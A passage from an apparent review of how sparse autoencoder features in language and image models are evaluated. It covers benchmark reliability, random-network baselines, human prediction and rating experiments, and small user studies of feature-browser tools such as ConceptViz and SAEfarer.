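Label scores are one part of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures. He ran each five times on the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single runs would have to be before the difference meant anything:

| Measure | What a high score means | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
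|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | Labels predict where features fire | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | A single feature can identify a concept, such as a profession | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one feature | The same, on 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | Edits change one fact about a thing and leave others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Removing features corrects a biased classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
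| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Removing features harms only the intended classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The two removal tests did worst. With 500 features removed, scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes them worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

The average label score was steady from run to run, which fits the finding that averages are more reliable than scores for single features. But a steady measure can still be too insensitive to be useful. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points, and only 7 of 34 measures could clearly distinguish the variants. The label score wasn't one of them. He also checked some measures against synthetic data with known features, but label scores can't be checked this way because the synthetic features have no meaning for a label to describe.

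### Comparison with human annotations

Researchers can also skip the feature labels and compare features directly with concepts that people have marked in the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes with annotated objects.

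For each attribute, the study finds the feature with the highest F1 score, counting each feature as either on or off. Because a concept can be split across features, it also builds small groups. A program picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that feature accounts for, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. Suppose ten birds have striped bellies and feature A fires on six of them and nothing else, giving an F1 of 0.75. If feature B fires on three of the others and one bird without a striped belly, treating the attribute as present when either feature fires raises F1 to 0.90. In the study, groups of up to three features consistently matched attributes better than single features did.

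A match could still be a coincidence, or reflect a background that often goes with the attribute. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, and checked the results with a classifier and by hand. The edit score is:

score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

If the matched features for stripes switch on and those for a plain belly switch off, the changes are +1 and −1, and the pair scores 2. For everyday scenes, the generator only removed objects, so the maximum score is 1.

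Both the F1 match and the edit score dropped clearly when the team replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and the edit score fell almost to zero. One existing measure of whether features have a single meaning barely changed on either set of images, and another did not show the difference on the bird images. However, the trained SAEs still matched far fewer attributes than classifiers trained directly on the embeddings, which means that much of the annotated information never became readable features.

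Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by accident, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For top-k SAEs on the bird images, the corrected match score kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. They recommend moderate sizes. This advice may not apply to the dictionaries in most browsers, which are much larger, are trained on activations for individual tokens or patches, and contain many concepts that nobody has annotated.

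### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can have an accurate label without reflecting anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained networks.

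A network with random weights still gives every occurrence of a word a similar starting vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and "the word 'river'" is easy to write and score as a label. In a control version, each occurrence got a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The trained and random networks differed in how many distinct tokens each feature responds to, which the researchers measured with entropy. Entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. A feature for one word and a feature for an abstract idea get the same fuzzing score if both have accurate labels.

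Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They conclude that label scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing results against a random network.

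*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and restricted what the dictionary could learn. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to use them. In a second, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third baseline's average label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and it also came close to them on probing and on editing facts.

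This third dictionary is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that gives training many ways to change the direction. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some tests. With one type of SAE, ordinary training explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, the third baseline 79 per cent, and the fully frozen versions about 60 per cent. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7. The results show that near-random dictionaries can score surprisingly well, but they don't show that training achieves nothing.

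The same study reports a more worrying result on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43 per cent. The synthetic features occurred independently, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement on SAEs.

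### Absorption and instability

A feature can also get a good label score despite absorption. In the earlier example, feature 6510 fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", because a more specific feature fires on it instead. A judge given the label "words that begin with S" would wrongly predict that feature 6510 fires on "short". But if "short" makes up one in 1,000 of the available inactive words, about nine in ten tests with 100 such words won't include it. SAEBench tests for absorption separately, and using close negatives could also reveal the gap.

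Rewriting the label as "words that begin with S, except 'short'" would make it accurate, but the network is unlikely to use such a concept. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) notes that theoretical work has traced both splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty. Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, partly to reduce absorption.

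The features also depend on the random seed used in training. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. If a browser has no feature for a concept, another training run might have produced one. Even a feature whose label scores well may be one of several ways to divide up the same activations.

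In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue that this instability need not mean the features are spurious. Some concepts vary continuously, and a network may represent them along a curve or surface instead of in one direction. The researchers found that activations for temperatures, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B form such shapes, and that moving activations smoothly from one value to another changed the model's output smoothly. An SAE can cover a temperature curve with several features, each for a limited range. One training run might divide the curve at 10 and 20 degrees and another at 15 and 25, producing different features that describe the same curve. Each feature could also be hard to label without its neighbours.

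This explains how instability could arise, but not how much of it arises this way. Bhalla and colleagues also found that SAEs often cover these shapes badly, with redundant features and features that respond to unrelated parts. They propose grouping features by how often the features fire together or exclude one another, a method that recovered the known shapes in a synthetic test. They warn that features with mixed responses make such groups unreliable in real dictionaries.

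## Experiments on how people judge features

Researchers often justify automated label scores by citing their agreement with human judgement. How strongly this agreement supports the scores depends on the task people were given. In a coherence task, people look at a feature's activating examples and rate whether they have something in common. In a label task, people decide whether a description fits. For example, *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) asked 32 people whether a highlighted region of an image was a valid part of a named concept. In a prediction task, people study the examples and then predict which new input will activate the feature, or where in an image it will activate.

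Suppose the top images for a feature all show beaches. Most people would call them coherent and accept the label "seaside", but the feature may actually respond to sand. If they then had to predict whether a harbour or a desert activates the feature more, anyone who believed the label would pick the harbour and be wrong. Coherence and label tasks let people fit an explanation to examples they have already seen, while prediction tasks check their answers against the network's activations. This check matters because annotators in the BERT experiment described earlier saw patterns in the top examples of random directions about as often as in those of neurons.

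### Ratings of language-model features

Adam Jermyn, an Anthropic researcher, gave all the scores in the 2023 blind test of activation intervals described earlier. Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the examples and the output tokens that the feature or neuron raised. Jermyn then gave up to 3 points for confidence, 5 for how well the strongly active tokens fitted the interpretation, 3 for how well the raised output tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. Jermyn could add a point if some raised tokens didn't fit but had clearly smaller effects, but the total was capped at 14.

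The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn couldn't even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Bricken and colleagues subjectively considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Including the output tokens made the test harder, but Jermyn was still grading an interpretation against the same material that had suggested it, and had to predict nothing. The sample also left out dead and very rare features, about 11 per cent of the dictionary. The gap is too wide for these choices to explain easily, but it comes from one rater who helped to develop the method. (To reduce this kind of bias, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge to rate its image features.)

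Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used human raters to compare types of SAE in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which tested a design that computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Five people rated 150 features from Pythia 2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma 7B, using McDougall's sae_vis pages. The features came in random order with their origin hidden, except that the raters saw Gemma's attention features separately because of a technical problem. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

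With these answers counted as 2, 1 and 0, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than features from ordinary SAEs (90 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that gated features were at least comparable, but not definitely better.

For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, five people each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, giving 405 ratings split equally between gated, top-k and JumpReLU designs. They saw examples from the whole range of activation and judged whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, whereas raters in the gated study judged mainly the strongest examples. The three designs received similar ratings, but with 135 ratings each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. If half of one design's features got a "yes", the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either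 way.

Both studies had people compare SAEs only with other SAEs, so their ratings can't show how much better a feature is than a neuron or a random direction. *Jumping Ahead* did include a randomly initialised SAE in its automated test, in which Gemini Flash wrote labels and predicted activations. The random SAE did much worse than the trained ones but still scored clearly above zero. Gemini predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the labels, so the test didn't check the labels on new text.

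In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Features from the two circuits the researchers had traced averaged 62.3 and 81.5, while neurons from one of these circuits averaged 30.2. Anthropic also found features more interpretable than neurons, but a typical feature seems much less clear to crowdworkers than it did to Jermyn. This difference could come from the raters, the models or the scales. The scores also suggest that the features researchers choose to write about are easier to understand than the average one.

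### A score for how similar the top images are

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score for image features. It is an average of the similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

MS = Σ w_ij s_ij / Σ w_ij

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images i and j, and w_ij is the product of the feature's strengths on the two images, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on two images, at 0.1 on a third, and not at all on seven others. If the first two images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the third, the score is 0.94 / 1.2, or about 0.78.

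The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give only 0.02 here. A sparse feature could never score highly under that formula, but the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so the researchers evidently divided by the total weight.

To check the score, they showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one feature or neuron, and asked which grid's images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Seventy-one workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 1,000 pairs, with three votes on each. The majority chose the higher-scoring grid 79 per cent of the time. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, the majority agreed with the score about 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, but when they differed by more than 0.5, agreement was above 90 per cent.

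The 79 per cent agreement partly reflects how the researchers selected the pairs, which they spread fairly evenly over small and large differences in score. In one of the SAEs they tested, features score 0.19 on average with a standard deviation of 0.17. Most random pairs would therefore have similar scores, and people would probably agree with the score less often.

In this coherence task, people judge almost the same thing that the score measures. The results are good evidence that the score tracks how similar the top images look to people. But a feature for the colour red might fire on cars, berries and lipstick, and get a low score despite having one clear meaning. A high-scoring feature could still have the wrong label, as with the beach photographs.

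### A simulation score for image features

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) adapted OpenAI's simulation score to image features and tested it on people. For text, a language model can read the tokens where a feature fires. To do something similar for images, the researchers divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.

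The next step uses the ten images that activate a feature most. A Gemma language model reads the captions for five of them, along with the feature's strength on each square, and writes a one-sentence explanation of the feature. It then reads the captions for the other five images and five random ones, without the strengths, and uses the explanation to predict a strength from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 squares. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

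Gemma explained one feature from an SAE trained on bird photographs as green vegetation. Its predictions of the feature's strength had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values, although it predicted 9 for some grassy squares where the true value was 5. The explanation also left out the sky. One of the captions Gemma had read described a blue and white sky, where the feature's strength was 6, as high as on a leaf.

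When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, the average score for one SAE fell from about 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. But captions can lose visual information, so a low score could mean a poor caption rather than an unclear feature.

The survey covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, and took 25 minutes on average. For each feature, participants saw five images with the feature's strength marked as low, medium or high on every square, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the strength on every square of ten more images. The researchers kept the answers of 16 of the 21 participants, excluding those whose explanations were missing or very vague for both features.

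Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature, so no correlation could be calculated for them. For each of the other 14, the researchers calculated one score for Gemma and one for the participants. The correlation between these scores was 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma and the participants therefore tended to do well on the same images, but the true correlation could be anything from weak to very strong.

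| Feature | Gemma's score | Participants' average score | Standard deviation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Most participants named the concepts correctly but found predicting much harder. One participant recognised a difference between the low and medium squares but couldn't tell medium from high. This supports using prediction tasks, since a naming test alone would have overstated these participants' understanding.

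The survey somewhat supports using Gemma in place of people for this task. It can't show that the score ranks features as people would, because it compares images within two features, both with familiar, visible meanings. Excluding respondents who gave vague explanations may also have made the features seem clearer than they are.

**The comparison of metrics.** Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three image networks, three datasets and three SAE designs. They then compared the simulation score with six established measures:

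| Measure | What it measures | Range across the 27 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Variation in the embeddings that the SAE reproduces | 0.89–0.99 |
| Density | Share of features active on a patch | 0.008–0.50 |
| Distance from the data | How far feature directions are from real patch embeddings | 0.59–0.87 |
| Redundancy | Highest cosine similarity between any two features | 0.21–1.00 |
| Connectivity | Share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same image | 0.56–1.00 |
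| Monosemanticity | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | 0.0004–0.11 |
| Simulation score | How well an explanation predicts activations | 0.02–0.43 |

The only correlations stronger than 0.6 in either direction were the three among density, distance from the data and redundancy. Two of these ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. For example, sparser SAEs had more redundant features, although according to the theory behind SAEs, sparse activity and distinct directions should go together. Neither monosemanticity nor the simulation score correlated strongly with any other measure. The researchers conclude that none of these measures is enough on its own to establish that features are interpretable.

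That warning is sensible, but some details make the lack of correlation less surprising. Connectivity was at its maximum for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The monosemanticity scores used the printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs. This penalises sparse features and may explain why the scores were so much lower than in the original paper.

The SAEs were also unusual. In the basic ReLU design, about half of the 12,288 features were active on a typical patch, far more than the 300 or fewer per token in Anthropic's Claude dictionaries. For each image network, this design's redundancy was identical to four decimal places on all three datasets and close to what random directions would give, so training may hardly have moved the feature directions. The comparison would be worth repeating with sparser SAEs and the corrected monosemanticity score.

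### Predicting where an image feature fires

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger prediction experiment on about 6,000 SAE features from six image networks. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature and nine of the natural images that activated it most, with heatmaps, then clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new image. In a second experiment, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

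The researchers ranked the clicked point against the rest of the new image's heatmap. If p is the percentile of the click and m is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, the score is:

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If the average value is at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th scores 0.875 and a click at the 30th scores 0.25. This puts chance at 0.5 for both small, concentrated features and large, diffuse ones. The table multiplies the scores by 100:

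| Network | Click score | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at predicting where those features fire, and their descriptions of them agreed least with one another. This is a reason to be wary of feeling sure about a feature after looking at its gallery in DinoVision, the map of DINOv2 features described earlier. DinoVision uses a different dictionary, but the same problem could easily arise there.

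Networks whose features fire in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to predict. This finding is suggestive because it rests on six networks. The experiment used features that were important for classifying ImageNet pictures, and typical features might be harder to predict. The heatmaps are approximations, although the broad order of the networks stayed the same when the researchers made them with a different method.

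### Do richer displays help?

Earlier experiments on neurons and other units of image networks varied what people saw before they made a prediction. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) asked people which of two photographs would activate a unit more. They were right 92 per cent of the time after seeing natural examples and 82 per cent after seeing synthetic images. The choice was fairly easy because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.

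Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, covered a different area in each of two copies, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. To choose correctly, people had to know which part of the photograph activated the unit. They recruited 323 crowdworkers and split them between five displays.

 

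With no examples, people were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would matter most. They were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time when they saw synthetic images, natural ones, a mixture, or natural ones with everything blurred except the most important area, and the results for these four displays were not significantly different. Two of the researchers took the test and did about as well. Top examples thus seem good at conveying a unit's general theme but much less good at showing exactly what activates it, and adding more kinds of picture didn't solve this.

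Even prediction tasks can have shortcuts. Many show people both the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least. Colin and colleagues replaced the top images with ones from the middle of the range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. In the original experiment, people had scored 83 per cent for the first network and 80 per cent for the second. Measured against the scores with mid-range images, the second network has the larger gain, at 27 points compared with 23.

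None of these experiments let people test their own inputs or steer a unit before predicting, which are the main things an interactive browser adds. The nearest evidence concerns explanations of a classifier's decisions. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and Kim (2025) studied 24 people identifying birds and found that interactive explanations gave them more control and helped them find relevant information faster, but also created new difficulties. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) reports that interaction doesn't reliably make people more accurate. Whether interaction helps people predict features is still an open question.

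*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests whether it helps to add pictures of a feature turned up and down, but GPT-5.6-Terra makes the predictions, so the results may not hold for people.

### When people and automated scores agree

For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language model's prediction task on 30 text features from Gemma 2 2B, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. This could happen if people and the model agreed on nearly all the passages because most were easy, while a few difficult ones accounted for most of the differences in score. The high match rate supports using GPT-5-mini as a substitute for people on this task, especially for averages over many features, but it gives less support for trusting the score of any one feature.

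In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were, without seeing the automated scores. With the same pass mark for ratings and scores, one researcher's verdicts matched the automated ones on 38 features and the other's on 37. This is weaker evidence than a prediction task would give, because the researchers didn't have to predict anything and a plausible but wrong description could have passed both tests.

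Errors in human ratings can also cause them to disagree with automated scores. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that crowdsourced ratings of labels were noisy, and proposes a statistical method for combining them that needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, Gemma predicted both features better than the average participant did. When people and a model disagree about where a feature fires, their answers should be checked against the network's activations.

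Even if people and a model both predict a feature's activity perfectly, this shows only that the activity follows a rule they can learn, not that the network uses the feature. They would also be able to predict the single-word features of random networks.

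## User studies of the tools

In user studies of feature browsers, researchers have mostly asked whether people like the tools. To find out whether a browser helps people understand features, they would have to give participants the whole tool and check whether the participants' conclusions are right.

### Twelve students try ConceptViz

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in language-model research and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had 20 minutes to find and validate at least one meaningful feature on a subject of their choice, such as food or history. They spent the last 20 minutes on a questionnaire and an interview.

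In the questionnaire, the students rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average ratings ranged from 4.33, for how easy the system was to learn, to 4.67, for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. Nobody disagreed with any statement, and only 4 of the 120 answers were neutral.

These ratings are encouraging, but they are too uniform to show which parts of the tool work best. The gap between the highest and lowest averages amounts to four people choosing 5 instead of 4. All ten statements were also worded positively, which tends to push ratings up.

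The set task, designed partly to test the students' proficiency, could have provided firmer evidence, but Li and colleagues don't report how many students found the right feature or how long it took. There may not have been a single right answer, since ConceptViz searches 26 dictionaries and several features could reasonably match "negative emotions". Many students said they had made unexpected discoveries during the free exploration, but Li and colleagues don't report checking whether these were true. The study also had no comparison tool, so the students might have done just as well with Neuronpedia's ordinary search.

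The interviews are more informative about problems. One student noticed that the map didn't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful. Another pointed out that choosing a layer requires some knowledge of how layers differ. A beginner would probably struggle with this, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not reflect the difficulties novices face. (The plant and superhero examples described earlier came from two domain experts, not from these students.)

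### SAEfarer: ranking features by a classifier's mistakes

Most feature browsers help users find out what a feature means. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which has the more specific purpose of helping users find features that tend to be active when a text classifier makes a particular prediction or mistake. The paper's main example is a language model that sorts news articles into four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The dictionary has 6,144 features, 8 of which are active on any given token.

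The tool ranks features using confusion matrices, which are tables that count how often a classifier gives each predicted label to articles of each true class. SAEfarer makes one for every feature, using only the articles in which the feature fires on at least one token. Suppose a feature fires on 50 articles, none of which is about sport or classified as Sports:

| True label | Predicted World | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
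|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Business | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| Sci/Tech | 2 | 10 | 7 |

The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and SAEfarer ranks the features by the share of their articles that match both. To find Sci/Tech articles that the classifier mistakes for Business, the user would choose "Business" as the predicted label and "Sci/Tech" as the true one. Ten of this feature's 50 articles match, so it scores 20 per cent.

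There are also two wildcards. "Any" matches every class, and "Different" matches every class except the one chosen for the other label. They produce several other rankings from the same matrix:

| Predicted label | True label | What the ranking looks for | Matching articles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Any | All predictions of Business | 1 + 24 + 10 = 35 | 70% |
| Business | Different | Wrong predictions of Business | 1 + 10 = 11 | 22% |
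| Different | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech articles the classifier gets wrong | 2 + 10 = 12 | 24% |
| Any | Different | All mistakes | 1 + 3 + 2 + 10 = 16 | 32% |

A score means little without the classifier's overall rate to compare it with. If the classifier mistakes Sci/Tech for Business in 2 per cent of all articles, a score of 20 per cent is ten times the overall rate. SAEfarer's page for each feature can colour the confusion matrix to show such differences.

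Rare features can also reach the top of the list by chance. A feature that fires on only four articles, two of them with this mistake, would score 50 per cent and rank above the one in the example. The list shows how often each feature fires, so a careful user can spot these cases.

The feature page has the usual activating examples and a box for typing new text. It also plots the classifier's average probability for each class against the feature's strength. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the probability of Sports is high at every strength.

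Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings treat weak activations the same as strong ones, although weak ones are often less specific. One feature's strongest examples are all about the Space Shuttle, but the feature also fires weakly on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. That article counts as much towards the feature's score as one about a launch.

The other weakness is that the rankings show only correlation. A user would need to ablate a feature to find out whether it contributes to the classifier's mistakes.

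### Five researchers try SAEfarer

Capital One's *SAEfarer* page describes an earlier version of the tool as a prototype. The evaluation was a pilot with five PhD students who all did research related to interpretability or explainability and were familiar with SAEs. In two-hour video calls, they followed a tutorial, answered practice questions with the tool and then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier.

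The students also scored the tool 90, 80, 80, 75 and 70 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average of 79 counts as "good" on a common scale for interpreting the results. As with ConceptViz, the study doesn't report how many of the students' conclusions about the model were correct. The practice questions had right answers, but Kerrigan and colleagues used them to check that people understood the tool and don't report the scores.

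The pilot was more useful for finding faults in SAEfarer, which shows only a few tokens around each activation. Students commonly asked to see the whole article. Some found features with high error rates where the classifier's errors seemed reasonable, but without the full text they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

Short extracts also made activations hard to reproduce. When a user copied an extract into the text box, the feature's activation could change because it also depended on parts of the article that the extract left out.

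Most of the students wanted to see every feature active on a given text, a prompt-centred view that some other browsers already have. Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them. Several were interested in groups of features that fire together, and one of them wanted to know which groups correlate with the classifier's mistakes.

Some participants doubted the dictionary itself, partly because they found features they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce. One participant called SAEfarer a nice tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other dictionary sizes and newer SAE designs, and ignoring the padding tokens that fill up short articles. A usability score can't separate problems with the features from problems with the interface, because people may like an interface even when the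 features it shows are poor.

### How much five or twelve people can show

Small studies are good for finding common problems. If a problem affects 30 per cent of users, the chance that at least one of five people encounters it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The missing context in SAEfarer is a common problem, and a small sample was enough to find it.

Measuring how often people succeed is harder. Suppose all 12 ConceptViz users had found the right feature. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that would still be reasonably compatible with the result:

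p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If all 12 participants had succeeded, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate would be about 78 per cent. If 10 of the 12 had succeeded, it would be about 56 per cent. With only five participants, all successful, it would be about 55 per cent. These calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the tool's users, but students recruited on one campus are not.

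### Controlled studies of related tools

Studies that compare an SAE feature browser with another tool or with no tool are hard to find. Several browsers have been demonstrated only through their creators' examples. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used their Concept Explorer to explore SmolLM2, and Yan and colleagues used their SAE Semantic Explorer to explore Gemma 2 2B. VisualScratchpad's three case studies also came from its developers. Such examples show what an expert can do with a tool, but not whether other people would find the same things.

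Non-experts have even fewer tools. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) list 11 interfaces for inspecting or changing a network's internal workings. They class only three as suitable for the general public, and some of them had worked on those three. None of the three is an SAE browser. One is TalkTuner, which shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their demographic group, and lets them change those inferences.

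The other two come from one team and show a chatbot's personality traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. The team uses difference in means, one of the methods compared in AxBench, to find a direction for each trait. A circular chart displays how strongly the current activation points in each direction. The studies of these charts are the closest available evidence on whether ordinary people benefit from seeing a model's internal activity, though they don't test SAE features.

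**Predicting a chatbot's personality.** In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Half were randomly assigned to see the chart of the chatbot's predicted personality before chatting with it. This group rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. But they revised their instructions no more often than the control group, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

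They did trust their chatbots more, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence of an effect, because the change in trust from before the chat to after it didn't differ significantly between the groups. More trust would also be a doubtful benefit, since the chatbots themselves were much the same. People predicted their chatbot's traits only before they saw the chart, so the study can't show whether the chart made their predictions more accurate. It does show that people can like a display very much without any measurable improvement in what they do with it.

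**Following changes during a chat.** The team's next study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), measured accuracy. In it, 246 people chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes and rated it on six traits, first without a chart. For a second chat, the researchers randomly gave them no chart, a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, or a chart that changed after every message.

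They compared each rating with the model's average internal score for that trait, with both on a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √[average of (rating − internal score)² over the six traits]

People without a chart typically had errors between 0.6 and 0.7 in the first session, equivalent to being off by that much on every trait. In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than those without one, by about a third of a standard deviation. People with the changing chart had smaller errors than those with the fixed one, by a similar amount. Only the group without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour.

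The random assignment and the measure of error make this a much better design than a satisfaction survey. However, the charts displayed the same internal scores that the researchers used as the right answers. The researchers argue that people couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the chart showed one moment at a time. But the changing version also had a panel tracing a selected trait through the chat, which would have helped people estimate the average. People may therefore have improved because they could read the chart, not because they understood the chatbot better.

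One participant ignored the chart and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy because its replies seemed kind. The chatbot's internal empathy score was negative throughout, so the rating counted as a large error. The researchers had checked that each score rose and fell with the level of the trait they asked the model to show. Even so, it isn't obviously wrong to judge a chatbot's empathy by its replies. A better test would have people predict what the chatbot does next.

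In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) compared sliders with typed instructions for changing the style of a text. Their tool generates 30 responses to a prompt, finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most, and has a language model label those directions. Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. Both interfaces used the same model, and half of the participants started with each.

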